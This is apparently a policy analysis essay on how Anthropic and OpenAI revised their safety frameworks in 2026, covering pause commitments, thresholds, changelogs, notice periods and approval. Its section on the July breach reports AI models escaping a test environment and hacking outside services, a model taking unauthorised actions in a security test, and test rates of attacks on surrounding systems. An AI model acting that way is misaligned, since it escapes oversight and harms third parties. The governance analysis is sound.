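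That hope proved wrong. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. One critic in the same discussion, however, thought that political support for slowing AI was about as strong as he had expected in 2023, or slightly stronger.

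Anthropic can more plausibly say it was surprised by how ambiguous the thresholds turned out to be. Karnofsky now calls it a mistake to have imagined a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious harm, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. Nobody had tried to apply thresholds like these before, so the company could hardly have discovered the ambiguity without using them.

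The timing is harder to defend, because for about a year people outside Anthropic could rely on a promise that Karnofsky, its policy lead, was trying to remove. Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not "a very recent update", and that he began pushing for the new policy in February 2025. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, told critics that staff had wide access to early discussion of something similar in January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 that spring, and both kept the pause commitment.

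### Could Anthropic take the promise back?

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, and from October 2024 the competitor clause made its required safeguards conditional on what rivals did. Karnofsky therefore describes the old commitment to pause as "implied", though he says Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

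Habryka pointed to an earlier exchange in which a critic said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger rebuked the critic, saying the conditions were "very clear", and quoted the commitment. Hubinger now says he was defending the clarity of the conditions and never claimed that they couldn't change. Habryka answers that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, which the policy did not mention.

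Thomas's account is the most useful evidence because it criticises his own side. He wrote that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than version 3.0 does. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, alleged that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments might have accepted stricter rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but he disputed the charge about voluntary measures because the company had meant the policy to make regulation more likely.

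Most of the critics Mowshowitz quotes did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz agreed about accountability but left open whether dropping the promise was itself a mistake, and he regretted losing commitments that Anthropic had treated as a serious matter to break. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise, which he thought showed more integrity than breaking it silently or changing the policy just before a release. He still regarded the promise as broken, and predicted that companies and governments would find it harder to trust later promises. He said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

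GovAI reached its similar view by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and later used the competitor clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures, which GovAI preferred. Anthropic still has a reason to understate the risk it adds under version 3.0, because it can justify a dangerous model by arguing that the model adds little to the existing risk. But it must now admit that the overall risk is high when it makes this argument, and it needs the board and the Trust to agree.

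Karnofsky also considered keeping the old policy in force and publishing the new one as a plan for when the company used the competitor clause. He did not think this would obviously have been wrong. He rejected it mainly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and because he feared that a last-minute change would lead other developers to think they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

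The dispute over whether a company may revoke a pause commitment is about the penalty for doing so. Karnofsky objects that people should not hold the mere fact of loosening a commitment against a company. Mowshowitz replies that the anger at the loosening was the enforcement mechanism, and he seems right. If a developer faces no penalty for withdrawing a promise it no longer agrees with, outsiders can learn from the promise only what the developer currently thinks. Karnofsky is right that the penalty also discourages developers from correcting bad commitments, and he does want some friction to remain. A sensible compromise would be to base the penalty on the developer's earlier behavior, so that a developer that had called its commitment provisional would face a smaller penalty than one whose staff had used the commitment to silence critics.

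Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he liked the emphasis on published risk reports, but he took the change as evidence that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that causes alarm. A METR employee wrote in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that METR's main purpose was to keep the world from being taken by surprise, though it might once have emphasised conditional commitments more.

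### How the revision procedure performed

Anthropic can change the policy only if its board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

The revision procedure protected fairly well against secret change. Anthropic published the policy and its reasons on the same day, and outsiders could soon argue about both. But much of their understanding came from a personal post in which Karnofsky wrote that the move away from unilateral pauses was the biggest change. In the official announcement, Anthropic explains at length why it restructured the policy but never uses the word "pause".

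The written record was the weakest part. For each of the 2025 revisions, Anthropic described specific changes in the changelog. For version 3.0, it wrote only that the update was a comprehensive rewrite and linked to the announcement, which omits several of the removals that GovAI found. The version history has redlines for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed the old commitments and said what happened to each.

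Protecting a commitment against change requires a safeguard, such as a body willing to refuse the change or a delay in which opponents can respond. Only Anthropic's board had to agree to the rewrite. Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved it "very recently", and neither the announcement nor the changelog describes any objection from the board or the Trust. The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic published it, so the public had no time to respond beforehand.

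Karnofsky does, however, describe the change as a "very long and effortful process" that lasted a year, and he rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy at any time. The old commitment evidently had some force inside the company, but outsiders could neither see the internal resistance to changing it nor add to it.

Anthropic's revision procedure had no stage at which someone independent could test the argument for a change before it took effect. The repeal does not by itself prove that the procedure failed, because if Anthropic was right about the effects of pausing alone, blocking the repeal would have done harm. GovAI suggested afterwards that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability level. Anthropic does respond to such comments, and it wrote version 3.1 partly because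 readers had found unclear passages in version 3.0, but by then the new policy had been in force for five weeks.

### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. None of these revisions restored the unilateral pause commitment.

| Version | Stricter | Looser | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | None | Feedback on Risk Reports need not come from separate reviewers | New wording for the research threshold |
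| 3.2, 29 April | The Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | None | None |
| 3.3, 26 May | None | Fewer occasions for a separate analysis of a new model | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff see full Risk Reports; reports may describe the position up to 30 days earlier | Several outside reviewers may divide a report between them |

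Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the delay duties don't cover. This corrected the impression that the company would pause only when it had to. But the statement created no duty, and Anthropic explained that it had always been free to pause.

The same revision changed the checks on Risk Reports. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to look for weaknesses in each report. The policy now only requires Anthropic to seek comprehensive internal feedback, which it may also use to improve the report. The changelog mentions a change in how the company uses this feedback, but the summary on its website does not.

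In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping an expert team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model has to replace a type of specialist who may number only in the hundreds worldwide, so that a well-funded team could go all the way from design to use, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. The new threshold therefore requires a more capable model but a less destructive weapon. Anthropic wrote in the changelog only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", so readers have to compare the two versions to see these changes.

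Version 3.4 cut back an internal check. Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with that clearance gets a minimally redacted version. The company said it was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The concern is reasonable, but the policy still relies on the employees who see the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

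## What happens when a threshold is reached while the policy is being rewritten?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it announced that it would change the policy that defines that level and requires a halt when a model reaches it. The policy did not prohibit this. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on changes and can act without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI does not appear to have used this power while deciding what to do with Astra.

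### From the breach to the release

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to Fortune (2026), one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

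OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Version 2 did not require either step. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, the policy requires it to review whether they are sufficient, but does not require a pause during the review.

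OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in its model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, let other work on it continue, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

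OpenAI's obligations under the framework depended on how certain it was. The framework requires a halt only for models that have reached the Critical level, and the halt lasts until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach that level, extra safeguards are enough. "Cannot rule out" is neither a finding nor quite a forecast, but OpenAI acted as though the milder rule for forecasts applied. Anthropic's 2024 policy, by contrast, treated a model as over a threshold unless the company could show that it was well below. Under that kind of rule, OpenAI's halt would have begun on 7 August.

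On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

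OpenAI therefore never publicly declared that the Critical halt was in force. By the time it called the model Critical, it had already decided that the safeguards were good enough. Whether it complied in August depends on when Astra actually reached the Critical level, and on whether OpenAI had by then "specified" a Critical standard. The detailed safeguards in version 2 cover only the High level. The nearest thing to a Critical standard is a passage in *Path to Astra*, which requires OpenAI to robustly prevent attackers from using the model for the kinds of attack that define the level, and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. OpenAI did not set a pass mark for either requirement or say when it had adopted them.

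The test results in the same post are encouraging but hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell what results would have kept the model in development. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, which left OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring to stop them. In tests based on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

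OpenAI was stricter with itself in applying the threshold. Part of the Critical definition requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the evidence OpenAI described included successful attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. A developer that wanted to avoid reaching the threshold could have argued that two systems are not "many".

### What became of the rewrite

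OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026, so the Critical halt still stands as written in April 2025. OpenAI linked to the 2025 update when it announced its finding on Astra, and the conditions it applied match version 2 almost word for word. After the release, it said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its protections from research to release.

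OpenAI had predicted, but not promised, that it would update the framework before it had a Critical model. An update by then could have settled the standard for such models. Instead, the company had to work out the standard while it had a valuable model waiting.

It is unclear whether the rewrite will weaken the duty to halt. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main security document, while OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. OpenAI wanted the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to better reflect future models and the environments in which they operate. It also said it intended to involve outside organisations. These changes could make the policy stricter, but OpenAI did not say whether it would keep the duty to halt.

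In the meantime, OpenAI has put new rules outside the framework. Its August post says that its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. This small pause commitment has a much clearer trigger than the Critical rule, but it appears in a blog post, so the framework's procedure for changes doesn't protect it.

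In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. The framework states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. It also sorts risks into its own tiers, and by mid-September OpenAI had not published a tier for Astra. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that this broke California law, while OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

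### Pauses that no rule required

Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer, and disclosed this around the start of September, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's remaining duties to delay did not apply, because it had not yet said that it had met its research threshold. In mid-August it had also said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026).

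On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks for its next model. Press reports differ on whether it delayed training or only release. Delaying only the release does little about the danger that appeared in July, when models caused harm during internal testing. A company can also keep improving a model, or using it for research, during such a delay.

By then Anthropic had announced that it met the research threshold, so one of its duties to delay could in principle have applied. That duty also required evidence about competitors, which Anthropic does not appear to have said it had. Amodei describes the steps the company took that autumn as voluntary and hopes to "formalize" them over time.

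OpenAI also chose not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Version 2 may have required this, since a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards before release, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

| Slowdown in 2026 | Stated reason | Did the developer's policy require it? |
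|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hardening its systems after the July breach | No |
| OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Astra might be Critical | Partly; the policy requires extra safeguards if OpenAI forecasts that a model will be Critical |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run, held until 28 August | Higher standards for training environments | Unclear |
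| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra not released | Safety concerns | Possibly |
| Anthropic: several weeks' pause in training | Two incidents | No |
| Anthropic: delay of at least six weeks to its next model | Security | Apparently not |

These pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes slow down without a rule forcing them to. They also show that the written thresholds missed something, since models that OpenAI had not rated Critical caused the July breach. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume whenever it chooses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety, which is a much looser test than the one in its policy. Steven Adler told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

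### Should developers freeze a threshold once a model is near it?

OpenAI could have weakened the Critical rule at any time in August. A developer could prevent this by adopting a freeze. Under a freeze, once the developer could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it would be allowed to strengthen but not weaken the threshold, the tests for it or the safeguards it requires. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has such a rule.

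A freeze on policy changes would mean nobody had to judge whether a late change was an honest correction or an excuse. It would have stopped Anthropic from excluding more insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, unless Anthropic had made the change earlier. It would also have kept the entry-level researcher threshold in place in February 2026, when Anthropic had just written that it was becoming difficult to rule out that the threshold had been reached.

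The Astra case suggests that a freeze need not be very disruptive. OpenAI went from its first warning to a release in about a month without editing the policy. But the old text was easy to comply with because it left the Critical standard for OpenAI to write. If version 2 had required security that could stop a determined state, the halt might have lasted for years. A freeze is most disruptive when the frozen rule is precise and demanding, and outsiders would most like to protect rules of that kind.

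Some flaws in a threshold also become clear only when a developer tries to apply it. When Anthropic removed the slowdown case from its research threshold in July 2026, its models were already close to that threshold. A freeze on changes would have kept in place what may have been a drafting accident, though it would also have blocked the less well explained changes in the same edit.

How much this matters depends on how often proposed changes are excuses. Let *p* be the chance that a weakening change is an excuse, *H* the harm if it goes through, and *C* the cost of holding up an honest correction. A freeze that stops the change is worthwhile if

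*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change that is only an excuse does 200 units of harm, and each week of delay to an honest correction does 10. A four-week freeze does 40 units of harm when the correction is honest, so it is worthwhile if more than one change in six is an excuse. A year-long freeze does 520, so more than seven in ten would have to be excuses. However, a short freeze may only postpone an excuse unless someone uses the time to examine it.

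A freeze could also make developers less candid. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after forming them. If the announcement had also frozen its policy, OpenAI would have had a reason to keep testing quietly, or to finish editing the policy before announcing them. An outside evaluator could start the freeze instead, but only if it had access to the developer's unreleased models.

A freeze on policy changes that lasted as long as any model was over the threshold might never end, because Astra's successors will probably be Critical too. The freeze also could not simply forbid all new text. OpenAI had to specify a Critical standard before it could end a halt, so barring it from writing one would have made the halt permanent. But a developer that is allowed to write a missing standard can set it at whatever level its model already meets.

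A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The developer could publish a weaker policy whenever it liked, but any model already in training would have to meet the old one. OpenAI did nearly this with Astra, except that the standard was missing. The rule should depend on when training began, not on the model's name. Otherwise OpenAI could have applied a weaker policy to the run it was holding back in August by calling the result a new model. The rule would also need an exception for thresholds that are plainly wrong, and someone other than the developer should decide when it applies.

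## What should the public record of a change contain, and when should it appear?

A rule that holds a model to the policy in force when its training began works only if people can find that policy and confirm its dates. Outsiders also need the old text to judge whether an edit weakened a commitment. Each developer decides how much of this history to keep and how early to publish a change, though some laws now set deadlines.

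### The parts of a usable record

A developer should keep a permanent copy of every version at its own web address. Anthropic's early versions gave a single address for the current text, so anyone who follows that address from an old article now finds different thresholds. A developer can also publish a hash of each version, which is a short code calculated from the file. Altering even one character of the file changes the code, so outsiders who save the code on the day of publication can check years later that the archived copy is the original.

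Each entry should give the dates when the responsible body approved the change, when the developer published it, and when it took effect. These dates show how long insiders knew about a new rule before the public did. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic posted an update to its policy on reporting noncompliance and noted that it had released the update internally in February.

The record should include a redline, which shows every edit, whether or not the developer considers it important. A list of "key changes" depends on the developer's judgment, which is how OpenAI could omit its narrower promise on fine-tuned tests. The record should also give a reason for each change, since a redline shows only what changed. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggests a useful standard for these reasons. It encouraged developers to keep refining their methods to narrow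 the gap between what a threshold is meant to achieve and how they currently measure it. A developer could state the threshold's purpose, describe the gap, and explain how the edit narrows it. Anthropic came close to this in July 2026, when it explained its new research threshold with a specific case and a statement of the threshold's purpose.

Developers should also label each change as stronger, weaker, mixed or neutral. They tend to choose vaguer words. In October 2024, under a heading that began "Clarified", Anthropic removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. It reasonably explained that such models were not yet dangerous, but removing a commitment doesn't clarify it. Developers will be tempted to label their own edits generously, but critics can challenge a wrong label more easily than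 a missing one.

Finally, the record should name whoever approved the change. None of Anthropic's changelog entries gives the date of the board's approval or the Long-Term Benefit Trust's advice, so readers have to assume that the company followed its procedure.

The record should also include new interpretations, because they can change what a developer must do without changing the text. Under a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if wording proved unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer and "aim to clarify the ambiguity in the next policy update". Version 3.4 still lets the officer interpret the policy, but it no longer includes the aim of writing the interpretation down afterwards.

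Documenting a small edit takes little work. In October 2023, METR revised its page on responsible scaling policies a month after publishing it. It dated the edit, linked to the original, and added a footnote to the paragraph it had changed. In the footnote, METR explained that readers had worried it would seem to be offering such policies as a good substitute for regulation.

### What developers keep now

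Of the three largest developers, Anthropic keeps the fullest public record of changes to its policy. By late May 2026, its website listed all eight versions published so far, with redlines for four of the seven revisions. But in the policy, Anthropic commits only to keeping the current version online. It does promise there to keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap available, though the Roadmap sets out goals rather than commitments.

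The Roadmap archive is also better organised than the policy's changelog. Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives the full wording of each former goal, the date the company set it, the target date, its status, and a note on what happened. The Roadmap page also has a numbered log with twelve entries between April and October 2026, one of which only corrects a typing error in a deadline.

Readers can check Anthropic's descriptions of its changes when the old wording appears beside the new. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of updating the public version of Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it "clarified" that the 90 days would run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic rewrote the document on 1 January and first deployed a model trained on the new text on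 1 April, the old goal, read literally, would call for publication by 1 April, while the new one would allow until 30 June. The change may reflect what Anthropic always meant, but it gives the company more time.

Anthropic retired this goal on 19 October, eighteen days after its target date. In the note, it reported that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than planned, and that it had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the Constitution because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The status "Retired" doesn't show whether the company met the goal, but readers can tell from the note that it met only part of the goal.

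The archive doesn't show outsiders changes to the parts of the Roadmap that Anthropic redacts to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Trust receive the full Roadmap. The archive also covers only goals, not the rest of the page. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to cover harm comparable to COVID-19. In October, the Roadmap still described the danger in the old terms, as damage "far beyond" COVID-19. A record of the May edit should have listed every other document that repeated the old definition.

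OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise less. METR collected the clauses in which twelve developers explain how they will update their policies. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind promises advance notice, a changelog, or a permanent address for old versions in its clause. Both companies have announced their revisions, but either could stop doing so without breaking its clause. Google DeepMind's clause does require the company to assess, as part of each update, whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. That assessment would be especially useful to readers because it should contain the real reasons for each revision, but under the clause it goes to the company's governance bodies, with no mention of publication.

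### Matching old duties to new ones

Redlining software finds the text that two documents share and marks everything else as inserted or deleted. If a developer moves a paragraph and rewords it, the software usually shows a deletion in one place and an insertion in another, without linking them. After a full rewrite, almost the whole old policy is struck out and almost the whole new one is underlined, so the redline doesn't show readers which duties have survived.

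The changelog entry for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy only links to a blog post. A table matching the old policy's duties to the new policy's would have served readers better. To make one, a developer numbers every duty in the old policy and gives each a row that records where the duty now appears and how it has changed, or that it has been removed. The developer then lists any new duties that replace nothing. If the old policy had 60 duties and the table has rows for only 57 of them, any reader can see that three are missing.

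The table below does this for some procedural duties in version 2.2, the last version before the rewrite, and compares them with version 3.4.

| Duty in version 2.2 | What version 3.4 contains | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Publish changes before they take effect | Publish on or before the effective date | Weaker |
| Aim to clarify unintended ambiguities in the next update | Nothing | Weaker |
| Prepare for emergencies, including a pause in training, and run exercises | Nothing | Weaker |
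| Periodically publish information on internal reports of noncompliance | Anthropic "may" give public notice of substantiated cases that pose a material safety risk | Weaker |
| Notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | Nothing | Weaker, unless another document covers it |
| Let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer | A choice of recipients, and quarterly updates to the board | Stronger |
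| Commission an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year | The same duty | Unchanged |
| Don't use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff raising safety concerns | The same duty | Unchanged |

Anthropic's changelog doesn't mention any of the five weaker entries. The loss of the exercises matters most for a pause commitment, since a company that has never practised stopping a training run will find it harder to stop one. Some of the other changes may have good explanations. For example, Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents, so the duty to notify the government may have moved to one of them. The developer would have to record that move in the table.

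The record has to match old and new provisions by the duties they impose, because a rewrite can rename a duty or narrow what a familiar term covers. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compared the old and new texts by hand after the 2024 rewrite. It noted that the first policy had required "containment", which covered the danger of a model escaping or being stolen, while the new policy required "security", which covered only theft. The practical loss was small because the old ASL-3 measures had not really dealt with escape either, but a reader who assumed that the two words meant the same thing would have missed it.

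A developer can also start from the new text and label each passage with its origin. METR (2025) did this in a marked-up safety framework, labelling passages as derived from the European Union's code of practice, a California law, or neither. Readers can find additions from such labels and deletions from a matching table.

### A sample entry

Anthropic's May 2025 edit on insiders is a useful test. It replaced a footnote carried over from the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). The middle column shows what a complete entry might look like.

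| Part | Sample entry | Did Anthropic publish this at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Version and effective date | 2.2, replacing 2.1; 14 May 2025 | Yes |
| Old wording | ASL-3 security excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Yes |
| New wording | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | Yes, with a redline |
| Direction | Weaker | No; called a "minor revision" |
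| A case that now comes out differently | An employee who can request access to the model's weights steals them. The standard no longer has to make this very hard | No |
| Reason | Weapons risk comes mainly from jailbreaks, and few employees could steal a model | Yes |
| Reason for making the change now | To be supplied by the developer | No |
| Models affected soon | Claude Opus 4, due for release on 22 May | No |
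| Approval | Board of directors, after consulting the Trust; date to be supplied | Only the general rule |

The missing parts would have added perhaps a hundred words. They would also have answered some of what Ryan Greenblatt asked after the release.

### How much notice developers promise

Anthropic now promises slightly less notice of changes than it did in its first policy. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) promised that updates would be "noted and reflected in this document before they are implemented". Version 2.2 still required the public text to be updated "before any changes take effect". Under version 3.4, the company can publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date".

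The difference is small in practice, because even an hour's notice would have met the requirement in earlier versions. But the new wording could allow Anthropic to make a decision in the morning under a rule it publishes that afternoon. Anthropic may only have been describing its existing practice, since version 3.0 took effect on the day it was published.

Changes in practice can take much longer to appear in the public record. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, generally in the next report. Because these reports can be six months apart and up to 30 days out of date, the public might not learn for about seven months that Anthropic had dropped a safeguard.

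The early guidance on these policies didn't specify a notice period. METR's summary of what a good policy needs included opportunities for outside critique but no number of days. In its section on scaling, the UK government accepted that developers might refine their thresholds periodically. It suggested that they could publish the thresholds and set them in consultation with outsiders, including government authorities, and that a board could sign off the policy. It set no notice period for amendments and stressed that it was not mandating any of these practices.

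Under a stronger proposal from the early debate, a developer would name a threshold and promise not to cross it until it had published its next policy and given the public a set time to examine that policy. A developer that published late would have to wait, so it would have a reason to publish early. Anthropic's abandoned promise to define each safety level in advance came closest to this proposal, but it included no time for public scrutiny.

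### How long should the public have?

Thirty days' notice is a reasonable starting point for changes that weaken a policy. Anthropic already asks outside reviewers to comment on its Risk Reports within 30 days, and those reports are harder to assess than most policy edits. A 30-day rule would also have required Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI to release o3, under the old rules or wait until the notice period ended.

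Public comment can also help the developer. GovAI reported that its first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mainly because of the lost pause commitment, but that it became more positive after studying the policy closely. When a change takes effect on the day it is published, such considered reactions arrive too late for the developer to use them. With a comment period, the clarifications in version 3.1 could have gone into version 3.0.

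Comment periods have drawbacks, however. A developer can ignore every comment, so it should at least have to publish its replies to the main objections. Drafts could also overlap. Anthropic published versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 27 days apart, so if every edit had required 30 days' notice, each new draft would have appeared before the previous one took effect. If policies become slower to change, developers will also have more reason to move details into documents like the Roadmap, which Mowshowitz describes as "fully subject to change". A notice rule should therefore cover any document that determines what a commitment requires.

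### Treating stronger and weaker edits differently

Most of these drawbacks shrink if only changes that weaken a commitment have to wait. Version 3.2, which gave the Trust new powers over outside reviews, could have taken effect at once. METR quotes one small precedent for treating weakening changes separately. Magic, which builds AI for writing code, requires board approval and input from outside advisers before it raises its danger threshold, though it applies the same procedure to any change in its tests.

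The difficulty is that someone has to decide which edits are weaker, and many are mixed. A developer can avoid that decision by following both texts during the notice period. Let *O* be the set of situations in which the old text imposes a duty, and *N* the set in which the new text does. Until the notice period ends, the duty applies in

*O* ∪ *N*

that is, whenever either text would impose it. After that, it applies only in *N*. If an edit only adds situations, *O* lies inside *N*, and the new rule applies in full from the first day. If an edit only removes situations, *N* lies inside *O*, and nothing changes until the period ends.

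The rule also handles edits that weaken a threshold in one respect and strengthen it in another. Anthropic's May 2026 threshold for novel weapons required a more capable model but a less destructive weapon than the previous version did. Under the rule, for 30 days a model would have crossed the threshold if it met either the old description or the new one. Nobody would have had to decide whether the edit weakened the threshold overall, and Anthropic would have gained nothing by calling it a refinement.

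This rule rarely delays urgent security fixes, which are the usual objection to advance notice. A fix normally strengthens protection, so it can take effect immediately. The developer doesn't need to edit the policy first, because it is free to do more than the policy requires.

The exception is an old duty that has become dangerous. Under version 1.0, for example, Anthropic had to ensure that the inputs and outputs of any ASL-3 model were kept for at least 30 days so that investigators could use them in an emergency. If attackers broke into the system that stores them, the safest response might be to delete the data and stop collecting more, which the old text forbids. Anthropic could not follow both the old text and the new one, and waiting a month would leave customers exposed.

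For such cases, a developer could suspend a duty without changing the policy. The suspension might last 14 days, and could become permanent only after the ordinary notice period. The developer would announce the suspension at once and name the duty, unless the name alone would help an attacker. The board would receive the full explanation immediately, and the public would receive it once the developer had fixed the vulnerability. Anthropic accepted a similar principle in 2023, when it promised to present the case publicly "to the extent possible" if it loosened its restrictions in an extreme emergency. But it set no time limit on the loosening, and without one a developer could make an emergency measure permanent without giving notice.

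## Who should have to approve a change that weakens a threshold?

Advance notice gives critics time to object before a developer weakens a threshold, but the developer can still go ahead. Stopping the change requires someone with the power to refuse it. The largest developers don't give that power to anyone outside their own management and boards.

### Who approves changes now

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) but doesn't need its agreement. The chief executive is also a director, so he can vote on his own proposals.

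At OpenAI, the chief executive can change the Preparedness Framework, and the board can reverse the decision. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, has a separate procedure. The Safety Advisory Group and several executives, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, may propose updates, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates "will be presented" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, "for oversight".

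Requiring a company to present a change to its board is a weaker check than requiring the board's approval, because the new text stands unless the board objects and has some other power to stop it. OpenAI doesn't say in the framework whether the presentation must come before the update takes effect, who makes the final decision, or which updates count as material. It promises to publish a changelog with its reasons for material updates within 30 days of making them, so the public may not learn of a change until a month later.

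OpenAI Ireland is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its board oversees their risks "for EU purposes". But OpenAI Ireland is a subsidiary, and a parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors.

The procedure also doesn't cover the most important promise here, which is to halt development at the Critical level. That promise is in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could weaken it without presenting the change to either body.

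Other developers say less about approval. Microsoft's 2025 framework has the company's chief responsible AI officer review updates before it adopts them.

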